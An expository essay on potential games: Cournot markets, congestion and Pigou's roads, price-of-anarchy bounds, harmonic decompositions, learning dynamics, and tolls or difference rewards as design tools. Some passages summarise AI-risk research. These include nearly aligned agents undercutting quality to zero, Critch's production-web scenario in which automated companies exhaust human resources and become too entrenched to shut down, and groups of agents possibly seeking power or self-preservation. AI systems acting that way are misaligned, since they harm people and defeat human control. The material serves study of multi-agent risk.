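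Monderer and Shapley gave a potential of this kind for any number of firms facing linear demand. They asked what the firms are jointly trying to maximise, and admitted they had no answer.

A monopolist maximises its profit, and a competitive industry behaves as if someone were maximising social welfare. In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, Slade (1994) derived the conditions under which a few strategic firms also behave like a single maximiser, whose objective she called "fictitious".

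In the linear example, the potential P equals total surplus minus half the sum of the firms' squared outputs. When n firms produce equal amounts, the subtracted part is Q²/(2n). With one firm, the potential equals the monopolist's profit. With two, it is halfway between joint profit and total surplus. As the number of firms grows, the subtracted part approaches zero, and ten firms would produce about 10.9 units for a total surplus of 71.4 out of a possible 72. The potential is therefore a compromise between the sellers' interests and everyone's, with a balance that depends on the number of sellers, and nobody in the market has any reason to value it for its own sake.

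Slade also showed that equilibria which are not maxima of the fictitious objective are unstable except in special cases. Suppose, for example, that two agents choose numbers x and y between −1 and 1, and both receive 3xy − x² − y². Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because either agent would lose by moving alone. But it isn't a maximum, since both would get 1 if they each chose 1. If y drifts to 0.1, the best reply is x = 0.15, to which the best reply is y = 0.225, and so on until both reach 1. This makes it more reasonable to predict a group's behaviour from the maxima of its potential, at least when small disturbances are common.

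Whether the firms' failure to maximise joint profit is bad depends on whose interests count. The firms would prefer a total output of 6, and competition costs them 4 in profit, but their customers gain 14. *Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand* (2012) measures efficiency by dividing the total surplus at equilibrium, which includes the gains of both firms and customers, by the highest possible total surplus. By this measure, our duopoly is 8/9 efficient, while a cartel producing 6 would be only 3/4 efficient.

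*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) instead measures welfare by the firms' joint profit. A game's selfishness level is the smallest multiple of total welfare that we would have to add to each player's own payoff to make some best outcome an equilibrium. For Cournot competition it is infinite. At the peak of joint profit, a tiny increase in output barely reduces joint profit, while the firm that makes it gains at a much higher rate, so no finite multiple removes the temptation completely. A finite multiple can still bring joint profit close to its maximum. If each of our two firms added ten times the joint profit to its own, together they would produce about 6.14 units and lose only 0.02 of the possible 36.

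### Congestion and Pigou's two roads

Shared resources provide a second family of implicit objectives. In a congestion game, each agent using resource r pays a cost cᵣ(k) when k agents use it. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every such game has an exact potential. If nᵣ agents use resource r, the potential is

Σᵣ [cᵣ(1) + cᵣ(2) + … + cᵣ(nᵣ)].

Each resource's sum adds up the costs its agents would bear if they arrived one at a time and each bore only the cost at the moment of its arrival. An agent that switches resources removes the last term from the old resource's sum, which equals the cost it was bearing, and adds a new last term to the other's, which equals the cost it will bear. Selfish agents therefore reduce the total of these sums whenever they reduce their own costs.

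Suppose three LLM agents send jobs to one server, and each job takes as many seconds as there are jobs running. Every agent waits 3 seconds, for a total of 9. Rosenthal's function is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. It omits the 3 seconds that later arrivals add to the waits of earlier ones, one from the second agent and two from the third.

For road traffic, where each driver is a negligible part of the flow, the sum becomes an area under each road's cost curve:

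Σᵣ ∫₀^{xᵣ} cᵣ(t) dt,

where xᵣ is the amount of traffic on road r. Martin Beckmann and colleagues introduced this function in 1956, and Sandholm's *Large Population Potential Games* (2009) builds on it in a general theory of potentials for very large groups.

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic example of how this goes wrong in 1920. Two roads connect the same places. The first always takes an hour. The second is faster when empty, and takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. Beckmann's function is

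x²/2 + 1 − x,

and its slope is x − 1, so it keeps falling until everyone is on the second road. No driver ever has a reason to prefer the first. Total travel time, however, is

x² + 1 − x,

which is lowest when half the drivers take each road. The average trip then takes 45 minutes, compared with an hour when everyone takes the second road. As drivers move from the even split to the second road, Beckmann's function falls from 0.625 to 0.5, while total time rises from 0.75 to 1.

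At the even split, a driver who switches to the second road saves half an hour but slows everyone already there slightly, by half an hour in total. Each further switch adds more delay than it saves. A toll equal to the delay would make drivers take it into account. Without one, the selfish outcome is bad even by the drivers' own standards, because half of them spend twice as long on the road as they would at the even split, and nobody arrives any sooner.

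### Agents that are almost perfectly aligned

Giving AI agents goals that are close to what people want does not always prevent such results. Conitzer and Oesterheld constructed a game in which this approach fails badly. Two AI agents provide a service together, and each chooses the quality of its part, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its quality q is the lower of the two numbers. People care only about q. Each agent's payoff is q plus a bonus, which is 4 if it chose the lower quality and 2 if both agents chose the same.

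If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, and the other gets 6. The other then does best by dropping to 5, which gets it 9. Undercutting helps an agent at every level, even from 1 to 0, which raises its payoff from 3 to 4. The only equilibrium is for both agents to choose a quality of 0, which gets them 2 each. Game theorists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma.

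The agents may not seem close to perfectly aligned when the bonus is 4 on a scale of 7, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that we can bring them as close to perfect alignment as we like by allowing more levels of quality. With steps of 0.001, for example, a bonus of 0.004 is enough to make undercutting worthwhile. An agent that undercuts by one step loses 0.001 in quality and gains 0.002 in bonus, so the agents can still reach zero quality, in 7,000 smaller steps.

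The game is a clear counterexample to the idea that aligning each agent separately is enough. It is weaker evidence that a group has a hidden goal, because the game has no exact potential, and so it shows that groups can do something terrible without maximising anything in the exact sense. Suppose the agents' qualities start at 0 and 1. The first agent moves up to 2, the second moves up to 3, the first returns to 0, and the second returns to 1. These moves change the mover's payoff by −3, −3, −2 and 0 in turn. An exact potential would change by the same amounts, so it would have to fall by 8 over a loop that ends where it began, which is impossible.

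The result also depends on the agents having no way to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms that consider only the agent's own payoff to reach the bad equilibrium, but most of their paper is about ways to avoid it. If agents meet repeatedly, each can make its cooperation conditional on the other's past behaviour. Software agents could also read each other's code. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma between programs, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is in equilibrium with its copy, and both cooperate. Even a harmless difference in the code would end this cooperation, so researchers have looked for more tolerant programs. One cooperates with a small fixed probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does.

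### Harm that no single agent causes

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) extended this kind of worry to human extinction. In its main story, companies adopt AI software that can do the work of managers. Those that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from the human economy. For a long time people benefit from cheap goods, which makes it hard to build a legal case against the companies. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

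Critch then retold the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that automate and keep up with the companies, and it ended the same way both times. He calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it tends to continue when something disturbs it, whichever agents carry out its steps. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going, because any company that slows down loses business to its competitors.

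This resembles the upward movement of a potential, and Critch cites Alexander's essay on Moloch as related work. But he declined to treat these processes as agents because he thought doing so would confuse more than it helped. His idea is useful because it suggests different remedies. People who attribute the catastrophe to many agents would give each one a strong preference against harming humanity, while people who attribute it to competitive pressure would try to reduce that pressure or change how companies interact. Critch thinks both remedies are probably necessary. He also supports some processes of this kind, such as competition among private regulators to find better ways of controlling AI.

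Critics doubt that the story works if each AI system serves the company's owners. Such a system could run an efficient factory and still spend the proceeds on what the owners want. If food or oxygen became scarce, it would have good reason to secure them. On this view, the story works only if the AI systems value production for its own sake, which would be an ordinary failure to align individual systems. Critch has answered that alignment comes in degrees, and that a board of directors under competitive pressure would reluctantly tell its AI chief executive to act too quickly for the board to check its decisions.

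The disagreement is partly about how much of a competitive advantage a company gains by neglecting human interests. Companies that look after people can survive if the advantage is tiny, but may not if it is large, especially early on. The story can't settle this because it specifies no payoffs. The arithmetic of the prisoners' game shows that the story is coherent, since nothing about the agents' incentives limits the harm they do to one another or to bystanders, but it doesn't show that the story is likely.

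In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues ascribe a goal to a group only when this helps to predict what the group will do. For instance, it would be odd to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but ascribing that goal to the colony predicts its behaviour well. Their AI example is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts, but together the bots might steadily shift users' political views. They suggest that groups of more advanced agents could also come to seek power or preserve themselves, even if no member does.

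They acknowledged the lack of evidence, and collective agency is the only risk factor they discussed without a case study. They knew of demonstrations with simple systems, such as termite-inspired robots that build structures without central control, but of no example among advanced AI agents, such as LLM agents, and none that posed an obvious risk. They also said that the methods for measuring such emergence require a lot of computation and are not yet convincingly useful. Under their definition, a potential would be a good candidate for a group's goal, because it predicts which moves self-interested members will make. However, the moderation bots might have a predictable effect on politics without having a potential that depends on politics, because the effect could be a side effect that none of their incentives reflect.

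### How bad selfish outcomes can get

Optimists can point out that in congestion games, a selfish outcome may not be the best one, but we can prove limits on how much worse it is. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In Pigou's example it is 1 ÷ 0.75, or 4/3.

For roads whose travel time is linear in traffic, a first bound follows directly from the potential. If road r takes aᵣxᵣ + bᵣ, with neither number negative, the total cost C and Beckmann's function Φ are

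C = Σᵣ (aᵣxᵣ² + bᵣxᵣ) and Φ = Σᵣ (½aᵣxᵣ² + bᵣxᵣ).

The two differ only by the factor of a half in the first term, so Φ is never more than C and never less than half of it. Since the equilibrium minimises Φ,

C(equilibrium) ≤ 2Φ(equilibrium) ≤ 2Φ(optimum) ≤ 2C(optimum).

Selfish drivers therefore take at most twice as long in total as perfectly coordinated ones on any network with linear delays. The objective they implicitly optimise differs from total travel time, but in this class of games the two are close enough to limit the extra delay.

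Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the exact limit is 4/3, so Pigou's two roads are already the worst case. A short argument shows why. Let fᵣ be the traffic on road r at equilibrium and oᵣ the traffic at the optimum. At equilibrium every driver is on a fastest route, so if we froze the delays at their equilibrium values, no rerouting could reduce the total. In particular,

C(f) ≤ Σᵣ (aᵣfᵣ + bᵣ)oᵣ = C(o) + Σᵣ aᵣ(fᵣ − oᵣ)oᵣ.

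The product (fᵣ − oᵣ)oᵣ is largest when oᵣ is half of fᵣ, so the last sum is at most a quarter of Σᵣ aᵣfᵣ², and therefore at most a quarter of C(f). This gives C(f) ≤ C(o) + C(f)/4, so C(f) is at most 4/3 of C(o).

The limit is higher when there are only a few agents, each large enough to affect congestion noticeably. George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias showed that it is 5/2 for linear costs. Three agents and six servers are enough to reach it. Suppose the servers are G₁, G₂, G₃, H₁, H₂ and H₃, and the cost of using a server equals the number of agents on it. Agent 1 can run its job on G₁ and H₁, or split it over G₂, H₂ and H₃. The other agents have the corresponding options, with the numbers rotated so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 1 for agent 2, and once more for agent 3.

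If every agent uses its own pair of servers, each has a cost of 2 and the total is 6. If every agent uses the three-server option, each H server has two users and each G server has one, so each agent has a cost of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the total is 15. An agent that switched back to its own pair would be the third user of one server and the second user of the other, so its cost would still be 5. No agent gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and its total cost is 5/2 times the lowest possible.

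In this example, minimising the potential would also have minimised the total cost, since Rosenthal's function is 12 at the bad equilibrium and 6 when each agent uses its own pair. The loss arises because the agents are stuck at the bad equilibrium. With linear costs, the equilibrium that minimises the potential has a total cost at most twice the optimum, by the same argument as for drivers, and Christodoulou and Koutsoupias showed that the best equilibrium has a total cost at most 1.6 times the optimum. For small groups, much of the possible loss comes from failing to optimise the implicit objective.

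These guarantees weaken as congestion sets in more sharply. If the second of Pigou's roads takes xᵈ hours, all drivers still use it and take an hour. But when d is large, sending a few of them the other way would leave the road almost free-flowing for the rest. For costs that are polynomials of degree d, the limit with many small drivers is 1.63 for d = 2, 2.15 for d = 4 and 3.08 for d = 8, and it grows without bound as d increases. With finitely many agents, the limit is about 9.6 for d = 2. Computer systems that work normally until they are nearly full and then slow down abruptly are closer to the steep case than to the linear one.

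The reply is convincing within its limits. It works because a congestion game ties each agent's effect on others to the delays or losses the agent itself suffers. When a driver joins a busy road, the same curve determines the driver's own delay and everyone else's. The extra terms in the prisoners' game are not tied to the prisoners' incentives in this way, so no general bound can exist for all potential games. The bounds also cover only the agents in the game. If the drivers' exhaust harms people who live near the second road, the total harm can be many times its minimum even when the total travel time is at most 4/3 of its own minimum.

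The classical bounds also assume that every driver takes a fastest route. In *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, Cheng and Jiang (2026) let drivers accept any route that takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest. For polynomial delays of degree d and small ε, total travel time can be higher or lower than at an exact equilibrium by a fraction of about √(dε). With linear delays and a tolerance of 1%, this is about 10%.

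Their example joins ten copies of Pigou's network end to end. Selfish drivers take the congestible road in every section, and the trip takes 10 hours. If each driver instead takes the fixed one-hour road in one section, with a tenth of the drivers doing so in each, every congestible road carries nine-tenths of the traffic and a trip takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours. A driver who never took the fixed road would take 9 hours. Everyone therefore accepts a route about 1% slower than the fastest available, and the trip takes 9% less time than at the selfish equilibrium.

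The same tolerance can also make things worse, by an amount that depends on the shape of the network. If the network is built only by joining roads end to end or side by side, a 1% tolerance can raise the total by at most 1%. Braess's paradox, where a new road slows everyone down, also cannot occur in these networks. On general networks, Cheng and Jiang found cases where the tolerance raises the total by about as much as it could have lowered it.

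## The view that most groups of agents optimise nothing

Optimists and pessimists disagree about what selfish agents jointly optimise, but sceptics doubt that such agents optimise anything together. A potential exists only when the agents' incentives are related in a very particular way. Without one, the agents can keep changing their behaviour forever without getting closer to any objective.

### A four-step test

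*Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) restates a test for exact potentials that Monderer and Shapley discovered. The test takes two agents with two options each and holds everyone else's choices fixed. The first agent switches, then the second, then the first switches back, then the second does, so the group ends where it began. Monderer and Shapley proved that a game has an exact potential if and only if the switching agent's payoff changes add up to zero around every such loop. They did not add up to zero in the Traveler's Dilemma, so that game has no exact potential.

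The coin-matching game, matching pennies, also fails the test. Suppose the first agent wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and both start by showing heads. The second agent turns its coin over and raises its payoff from −1 to 1, a gain of 2. The first then turns its own coin over and also gains 2. Two more moves, each gaining 2, return both coins to heads. The gains total 8, but a potential's changes would have to sum to zero over the cycle, so the game has no potential. It has no ordinal potential either, because that would have to rise with every gain and still return to its starting value.

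When choices vary continuously, the test is whether a small change in one agent's choice alters a second agent's incentive by exactly as much as the same change in the second's choice alters the first's. Yildiz applies this to sellers who set prices, and finds an exact potential only if demand is linear and symmetric. If a supermarket's price rise sends ten customers to the corner shop, an equal rise at the shop must send ten to the supermarket, a condition few real markets would meet exactly.

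### How rare potential games are

A game with n agents and h choices each is a list of n·hⁿ payoffs. In a potential game, they consist of the potential, with hⁿ values, and an extra term for each agent that depends only on the others' choices, with hⁿ⁻¹ values. One of these numbers is redundant, because we can add a constant to the potential and subtract it from every extra term without changing any payoff. Exact potential games therefore fill

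hⁿ + n·hⁿ⁻¹ − 1

of the n·hⁿ dimensions, as Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, showed. With two agents and ten choices each, this is 119 of 200. The fraction is close to 1/n + 1/h, so it falls to about a fifth for ten agents with ten choices each.

If we draw a game's payoffs at random from a continuous range, the chance that it has an exact potential is zero, just as a randomly thrown dart has no chance of landing exactly on a given line. This is weaker evidence than it seems that most groups optimise nothing. The chance is also zero for two agents with two choices each, even though potential games fill 7 of the 8 dimensions in that case and a random game is often close to a potential game.

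Ordinal potentials, which only have to match the direction of each payoff change, are common in very small games. In a random two-by-two game, each of the four possible switches is equally likely to be a gain in either direction. Only 2 of the 16 resulting patterns are cycles, so 7/8 of these games have an ordinal potential. A two-player game with ten choices each contains 2,025 two-by-two games, and a cycle in any of them rules out an ordinal potential. We can divide the table of outcomes into 25 two-by-two games that don't overlap, and the chance that none of them is a cycle is (7/8)²⁵, which is under 4%. The other 2,000 reduce it further. The sceptics are therefore right that most larger random games have no potential, even by this looser standard.

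### Splitting a game into parts

Candogan and colleagues also showed that every finite game splits in exactly one way into three parts. The non-strategic part contains the payoff terms that do not affect incentives. The potential part contains the incentives that fit a single function, and the harmonic part contains the incentives that form cycles.

*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) gives an example with two agents. The table adds the split and lists the first agent's choice and payoff first.

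| Choices | Payoffs | Non-strategic part | Potential part | Harmonic part | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 8, 2 | 5, 5 | 2, −2 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| A, B | 8, 8 | 10, 5 | −1, 2 | −1, 1 | 4 |
| B, A | 2, 2 | 5, 6 | −2, −5 | −1, 1 | −4 |
| B, B | 12, 10 | 10, 6 | 1, 5 | 1, −1 | 6 |

The non-strategic part is each agent's average payoff over its own two options, given what the other does. The other two parts come from the payoff changes around a loop that starts with both agents choosing A. The second agent gains 6 by switching to B, and the first then gains 4 by doing the same. The second loses 8 by switching back to A, and the first gains 6 by following. These changes add up to 8, so the game has no exact potential. Spreading the 8 evenly over the four steps gives 2 per step, which is the harmonic part. Subtracting it leaves changes of 4, 2, −10 and 4, which add up to zero and so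 fit a potential.

The harmonic part here is exactly matching pennies. The agents are playing a potential game and matching pennies at the same time, with the same two choices. The potential game outweighs matching pennies, so agents who improve their payoffs one at a time always end up both choosing B, where the potential is highest. They would cycle only if the stakes in matching pennies were more than five times as high.

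Candogan and colleagues describe the potential part as capturing common interests and the harmonic part as capturing conflict, but this is only a rough guide. Suppose each of two agents can take 1 unit of payoff from the other. Their payoffs always add to zero, so their interests are completely opposed, but the number of agents who take is an exact potential.

### Learning that goes round in circles

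A game with no potential part is called a harmonic game. Except in special cases, such a game has no equilibrium unless the agents randomise. It always has an equilibrium in which every agent picks each of its options with equal probability, but learning agents generally don't settle there.

In matching pennies, suppose each agent gradually shifts towards whichever side of the coin currently pays better. If the first agent shows heads more than half the time, the second shifts towards tails. Once the second mostly shows tails, the first shifts towards tails too, which sends the second back towards heads. Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second agents show heads. In the standard model of this process, called replicator dynamics, the quantity

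x(1 − x)y(1 − y)

never changes. It is highest at the equilibrium, where both probabilities are one half, so agents that start anywhere else circle the equilibrium without getting closer. They respond sensibly to their incentives the whole time, and the group gets nowhere.

*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof that these dynamics do not converge in any harmonic game. Instead they are recurrent, meaning the agents keep returning close to where they started.

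Most games have both a potential part and a harmonic part, and Bichler and colleagues measured the mixture with a score they call "potentialness". It is the size of the potential part's payoff changes divided by the sum of the sizes of both parts' changes, where size is the square root of the sum of squares. Matching pennies scores 0, the prisoner's dilemma scores 1, and the game in the table scores about 0.74. They generated a million random games for each combination of number of agents and number of choices, and found that the average score fell as either number grew. They then had agents learn by a standard algorithm that shifts probability towards options with higher payoffs. Learning rarely converged to equilibrium in games that scored below 0.4 and mostly did in games that scored above 0.6, although results could differ considerably between games with similar scores.

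They also scored several auctions. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid, including the losers. Suppose two agents compete for a prize worth 10. They outbid each other until the bids are near 10, when the loser does better by bidding nothing. The winner can then cut its bid almost to zero, and the bidding starts again. This auction scored very low, and the learning agents did not converge. First-price and second-price auctions scored much higher, and the agents converged in both. When each bidder in the all-pay auction had a private value for the prize, unknown to its rivals, the auction's score rose and the agents could learn an equilibrium.

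Convergence is still weak evidence of an implicit objective. As Bichler and colleagues note, the chance that a random game has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as the game grows. Most large random games therefore have a state where the agents could settle, even though almost none have a potential.

### Games that almost have a potential

When a game has no exact potential, an approximate one may be enough. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo compare what an agent gains from the same change in two games, when only that agent changes. They define the distance between the games as the largest difference in gain over all such changes. A near-potential game is a small distance δ from some potential game. In the table's game, δ is 2 because the harmonic part alters each gain by 2.

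At an equilibrium of the nearby potential game, no agent can gain in that game by changing its choice, so in the original game no agent can gain more than δ.

The guarantee about where agents end up is much looser. If a game has K combinations of choices, agents who keep making improving moves eventually stay among combinations where no one could gain more than δK by moving. Suppose their moves form a loop that repeats no combination before returning to its start, so it has at most K moves. The nearby potential returns to its starting value, and each agent's gain differs from the change in the potential by at most δ, so the gains in the loop add up to at most δK. Since every gain is positive, no single one can exceed δK.

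In the table's game, δK is 2 × 4 = 8. No agent can gain more than 8 in that game, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the agents do reach the equilibrium. Ten agents with ten choices each have ten billion combinations, so δ would have to be tiny for the bound to be informative. Real groups may do far better than this worst-case bound, but it doesn't justify treating a large group as a single maximiser just because its incentives are roughly consistent.

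When a game is far from having a potential, tiny errors in measuring its payoffs can matter a great deal. Candogan and colleagues give a game in which both agents settle on choosing B if the first agent's payoff from that outcome is slightly above zero, but cycle forever if it is slightly below. An analyst who measured that payoff with a small error could predict the wrong behaviour.

### Order without a shared objective

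A group can also settle down without having a potential. In *Smooth Markets*, Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) studied agents that each have their own objective and also trade in pairs, where one agent's revenue is the other's cost. They call such a game a smooth market. Training two neural networks against each other often has this form.

Suppose the first agent chooses a number x and the second chooses y, with profits

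xy − 0.05x² and −xy − 0.05y².

Raising y increases the first agent's incentive to raise x, but raising x reduces the second agent's incentive to raise y, so there is no exact potential. If each agent continuously adjusts its number in the direction that increases its own profit, the numbers spiral towards the equilibrium, where both are zero.

If the second agent's profit contains xy instead of −xy, the game has an exact potential, xy − 0.05(x² + y²). But agents who start at x = y = 1 increase their numbers without limit, because each agent gains more from increasing its number when the other's is larger. When choices are unlimited, a potential is neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to settle.

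For the first pair, x² + y² falls steadily, but this is weak evidence that the pair is minimising an objective. The quantity is just the squared distance from the point where the agents stop. Any group that settles gets closer to where it settles, so if that counted as an objective, the idea would have little content. The quantity also fails to predict individual moves. When x is 0 and y is 1, the first agent gains by raising x, which increases x² + y².

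Balduzzi and colleagues proved that equilibria of smooth markets are locally stable, and that agents with strictly concave profits converge whatever their relative learning speeds. If returns eventually diminish for every agent, their choices also stay within bounds. These results assume that agents adjust continuously. In the example above, agents still spiral inwards if each step is 0.1 times the slope of their profit, but spiral outwards if it is 0.5 times the slope.

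K. Eric Drexler had drawn a related conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating text or designing a circuit. He argued that the collection could be extremely capable without acting as one agent, even if every service were rational. There is no standard way to combine many agents' utilities into one, and rational agents can fail to reach a Pareto-efficient outcome.

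The point about efficiency doesn't support the conclusion by itself, because two prisoners who both confess also miss a Pareto-efficient outcome even though they maximise a common function. Matching pennies supports Drexler better, since both agents are rational and the pair has no consistent direction. It shows that a collection of services need not have an objective, but whether a particular collection has one depends on how its members' payoffs interact.

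### Prices that never settle

Economists reached a similar conclusion about markets in the early 1970s. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that ordinary assumptions about individual buyers place almost no restrictions on how total demand responds to prices. Suppose a rule gives the shortage or surplus of each good at each set of prices. If the rule is continuous, depends only on relative prices, and makes the total value of the shortages equal that of the surpluses, then some economy of well-behaved consumers has exactly those shortages and surpluses, as long as no price is close to zero. The economy needs only as many consumers as goods.

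If prices rise in response to shortages and fall in response to surpluses, they can therefore follow almost any path, including endless cycles. Herbert Scarf gave an example in 1960 with three goods and three consumers, each of whom owns one unit of a different good. The owner of good 1 wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, the owner of good 2 wants goods 2 and 3, and the owner of good 3 wants goods 3 and 1. At prices of 2, 1 and 1, the owner of good 1 is rich and buys two-thirds of a unit of each good it wants. Good 1 is in balance, but demand for good 2 exceeds supply by a sixth of a unit, and good 3 has a surplus of the same size. The price of good 2 rises, which makes its owner richer and increases demand for good 3. The shortage keeps passing from one good to the next. As prices adjust, the product of the three prices stays constant, so they circle the equilibrium as the coin players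 do.

The theorem is consistent with the optimists' results. An equilibrium still exists and still maximises Negishi's weighted sum of utilities. But the weights depend on the equilibrium, so they don't define a fixed function that rises as prices adjust towards it. In the Fisher markets where price adjustment is gradient descent, buyers have fixed budgets, whereas Scarf's consumers earn their income by selling, so every price change also changes what they can afford. AI agents that a company gives fixed budgets for computing time are closer to the Fisher buyers, while agents that fund themselves by selling to one another are closer to Scarf's consumers.

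### The games people build

The payoffs in real systems are not drawn at random. When agents share a server or a road, for example, the same physical limit slows all of them, which gives their payoffs the structure that a potential requires. *Graphical Potential Games* (2015) lists several standard families of potential games, including coordination and congestion games. Sandholm adds models of competition between genes and of charges for externalities. Chen and Maheshwari (2026), in *Distributed Learning of α-Potential Functions in Strategic Multi-agent Systems*, note that researchers have also derived approximate potentials for some network games and for congestion that changes over time.

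Some failures of the exact test are harmless too. Suppose two agents share two servers. One agent's job takes 2 seconds alone and the other's takes 1, but if they use the same server, each waits 3 seconds. The agent with the longer job saves 1 second by moving to the empty server, and the other loses 2 by following it. If they then make the same two moves back to the original server, their payoff changes sum to 1 − 2 + 1 − 2 = −2. An exact potential requires a sum of zero, so this game has none. It does have a weighted potential, equal to 1 when the agents are apart and 0 when they are together, whose changes match the first agent's payoff changes and half of the second's. Both agents do better apart, and the test fails only because they gain different amounts.

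The list of standard families partly reflects what theorists choose to study, since games with potentials are easier to analyse. People also build systems that resemble matching pennies. Spam filters are built to predict what spammers will write, and spammers try to be unpredictable. The same applies to fraud detection and many kinds of cyberattack and defence. If agents share servers while some attack others, the group's incentives will have both a potential part and a part like matching pennies, and the balance between them may change as the agents discover new options.

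To find out how common near-potentials are, we would need to measure this balance in deployed systems as well as textbook games. The full calculation quickly becomes impractical, since the matrix that Bichler and colleagues use would have about 2 × 10²³ entries for ten agents with ten choices each. But an operator who can replay a system from a saved state could sample the four-step loops. For each loop, the operator would take two agents with two realistic options each and record what both earn under the four combinations, with everything else fixed. The harmonic share of the loop is the squared total of the four payoff changes, divided by four times the sum of their squares.

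This share is 0 for a potential game and 1 for matching pennies. It is about 0.11 for the game in the table and averages 0.25 across games with independent random payoffs. The operator would have to try different weights for the agents' payoffs to avoid counting cases like the two servers as failures. If the shares were close to zero across many kinds of deployment, disputes about whether the implicit objective is good or bad would apply to most real groups of agents. Shares near a quarter would mean that the agents' incentives are no more consistent than random payoffs.

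## The view that designers can choose the group's objective

Potential games are rare among all possible games, but engineers who build a multi-agent system can design one. They can choose the function they want the agents to maximise, then work out rewards or charges that make it the potential. The method depends mainly on whether they can rewrite the agents' goals or only add payments, and on what they know about the agents' costs.

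### Tolls

In Pigou's example, a driver who joins the congestible road, which takes x hours when a share x of drivers use it, adds a total delay of x to the others. Suppose each driver on it pays a toll worth x hours of their time. The road then costs each of them 2x, so drivers leave for the one-hour road until 2x equals 1, which happens when half remain. The toll has also changed the potential. The area under 2t from 0 to x is x², so the drivers now minimise

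x² + 1 − x,

which is total travel time.

The same toll works on any network. If road r takes cᵣ(xᵣ) hours when its traffic is xᵣ, the toll is xᵣcᵣ′(xᵣ), the traffic times the slope of the delay. The delay and toll together equal the slope of xᵣcᵣ(xᵣ), the road's total travel time, so the area under the road's new cost curve is that total. Economists call this marginal-cost pricing. *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) describes it as a well-known cure for the inefficiency of selfish routing.

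*Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) uses a fixed version of the toll, calculated at the best traffic pattern. It assumes that each road's delay depends only on its own traffic and that the total number of trips doesn't change. On Pigou's road, the fixed toll is half an hour, and the drivers still split evenly. Their potential is now x²/2 − x/2 + 1, which is a different function from total travel time but has its minimum at the same split, so a designer who only cares where the drivers end up doesn't need to match the whole function.

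Drivers pay the toll in money, so the designer has to know what an hour is worth to them. If it is worth twice the designer's estimate, the toll deters them only half as much. Two-thirds of drivers then use the congestible road, and the average trip takes about 47 minutes instead of 45. Even with the correct toll, a driver on the congestible road spends half an hour travelling and pays the equivalent of another half hour, so nobody is better off than before unless they get some of the revenue back. The revenue is worth 15 minutes per driver, and sharing it equally would hardly affect anyone's incentives.

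When there are only a few agents, the toll for using a resource with k users is the cost that one user adds to the others, (k − 1)(c(k) − c(k − 1)). Total cost is again the potential, but the agents can still get stuck at a bad equilibrium. In the earlier example with three agents and six servers, an agent at the bad equilibrium had a cost of 5 whether it stayed or switched back to its own pair of servers. With tolls, staying costs 7 and switching costs 8. Each agent now prefers to stay because switching alone would raise the total cost from 15 to 16, even though all three switching together would cut it to 6.

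These tolls guarantee that the best outcome is an equilibrium, but *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) proves that with linear costs, the worst equilibrium can cost three times the optimum, compared with 2.5 times without tolls. In one of its examples, the tolls raise the cost of the worst equilibrium from 2 to 6.

### Paying agents for the difference they make

Tolls leave the agents' original goals in place. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, treat them as a special case of giving each agent a new goal, which need not have anything to do with its old one. Let G be the score the designer wants the group to maximise. A difference reward pays agent i

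G(all agents) − G(all agents except i).

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so when the agent changes its choice, its reward changes by exactly as much as G. This makes G an exact potential. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this reward "wonderful life utility" because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed.

Suppose two AI agents work for a software team, and each can work on either a new feature or a bug. The feature is worth 12 to the team if one agent works on it and 14 if both do. The bug fix is worth 5 whether one or both work on it. The table compares difference rewards with splitting each task's value equally among the agents who work on it.

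| Agents' choices | Team's score | Equal shares | Potential under equal shares | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both on the feature | 14 | 7, 7 | 19 | 2, 2 |
| one on each | 17 | 12, 5 | 17 | 12, 5 |
| both on the bug | 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 7.5 | 0, 0 |

Under equal shares, an agent working alone on the bug gains 2 by joining the other on the feature, but the team loses 3. Both agents end up on the feature, where the potential is highest. Under difference rewards, the second agent on the feature gets only the 2 it adds, so it does better by fixing the bug for 5. The potential is now the team's score, and the agents reach the maximum score of 17.

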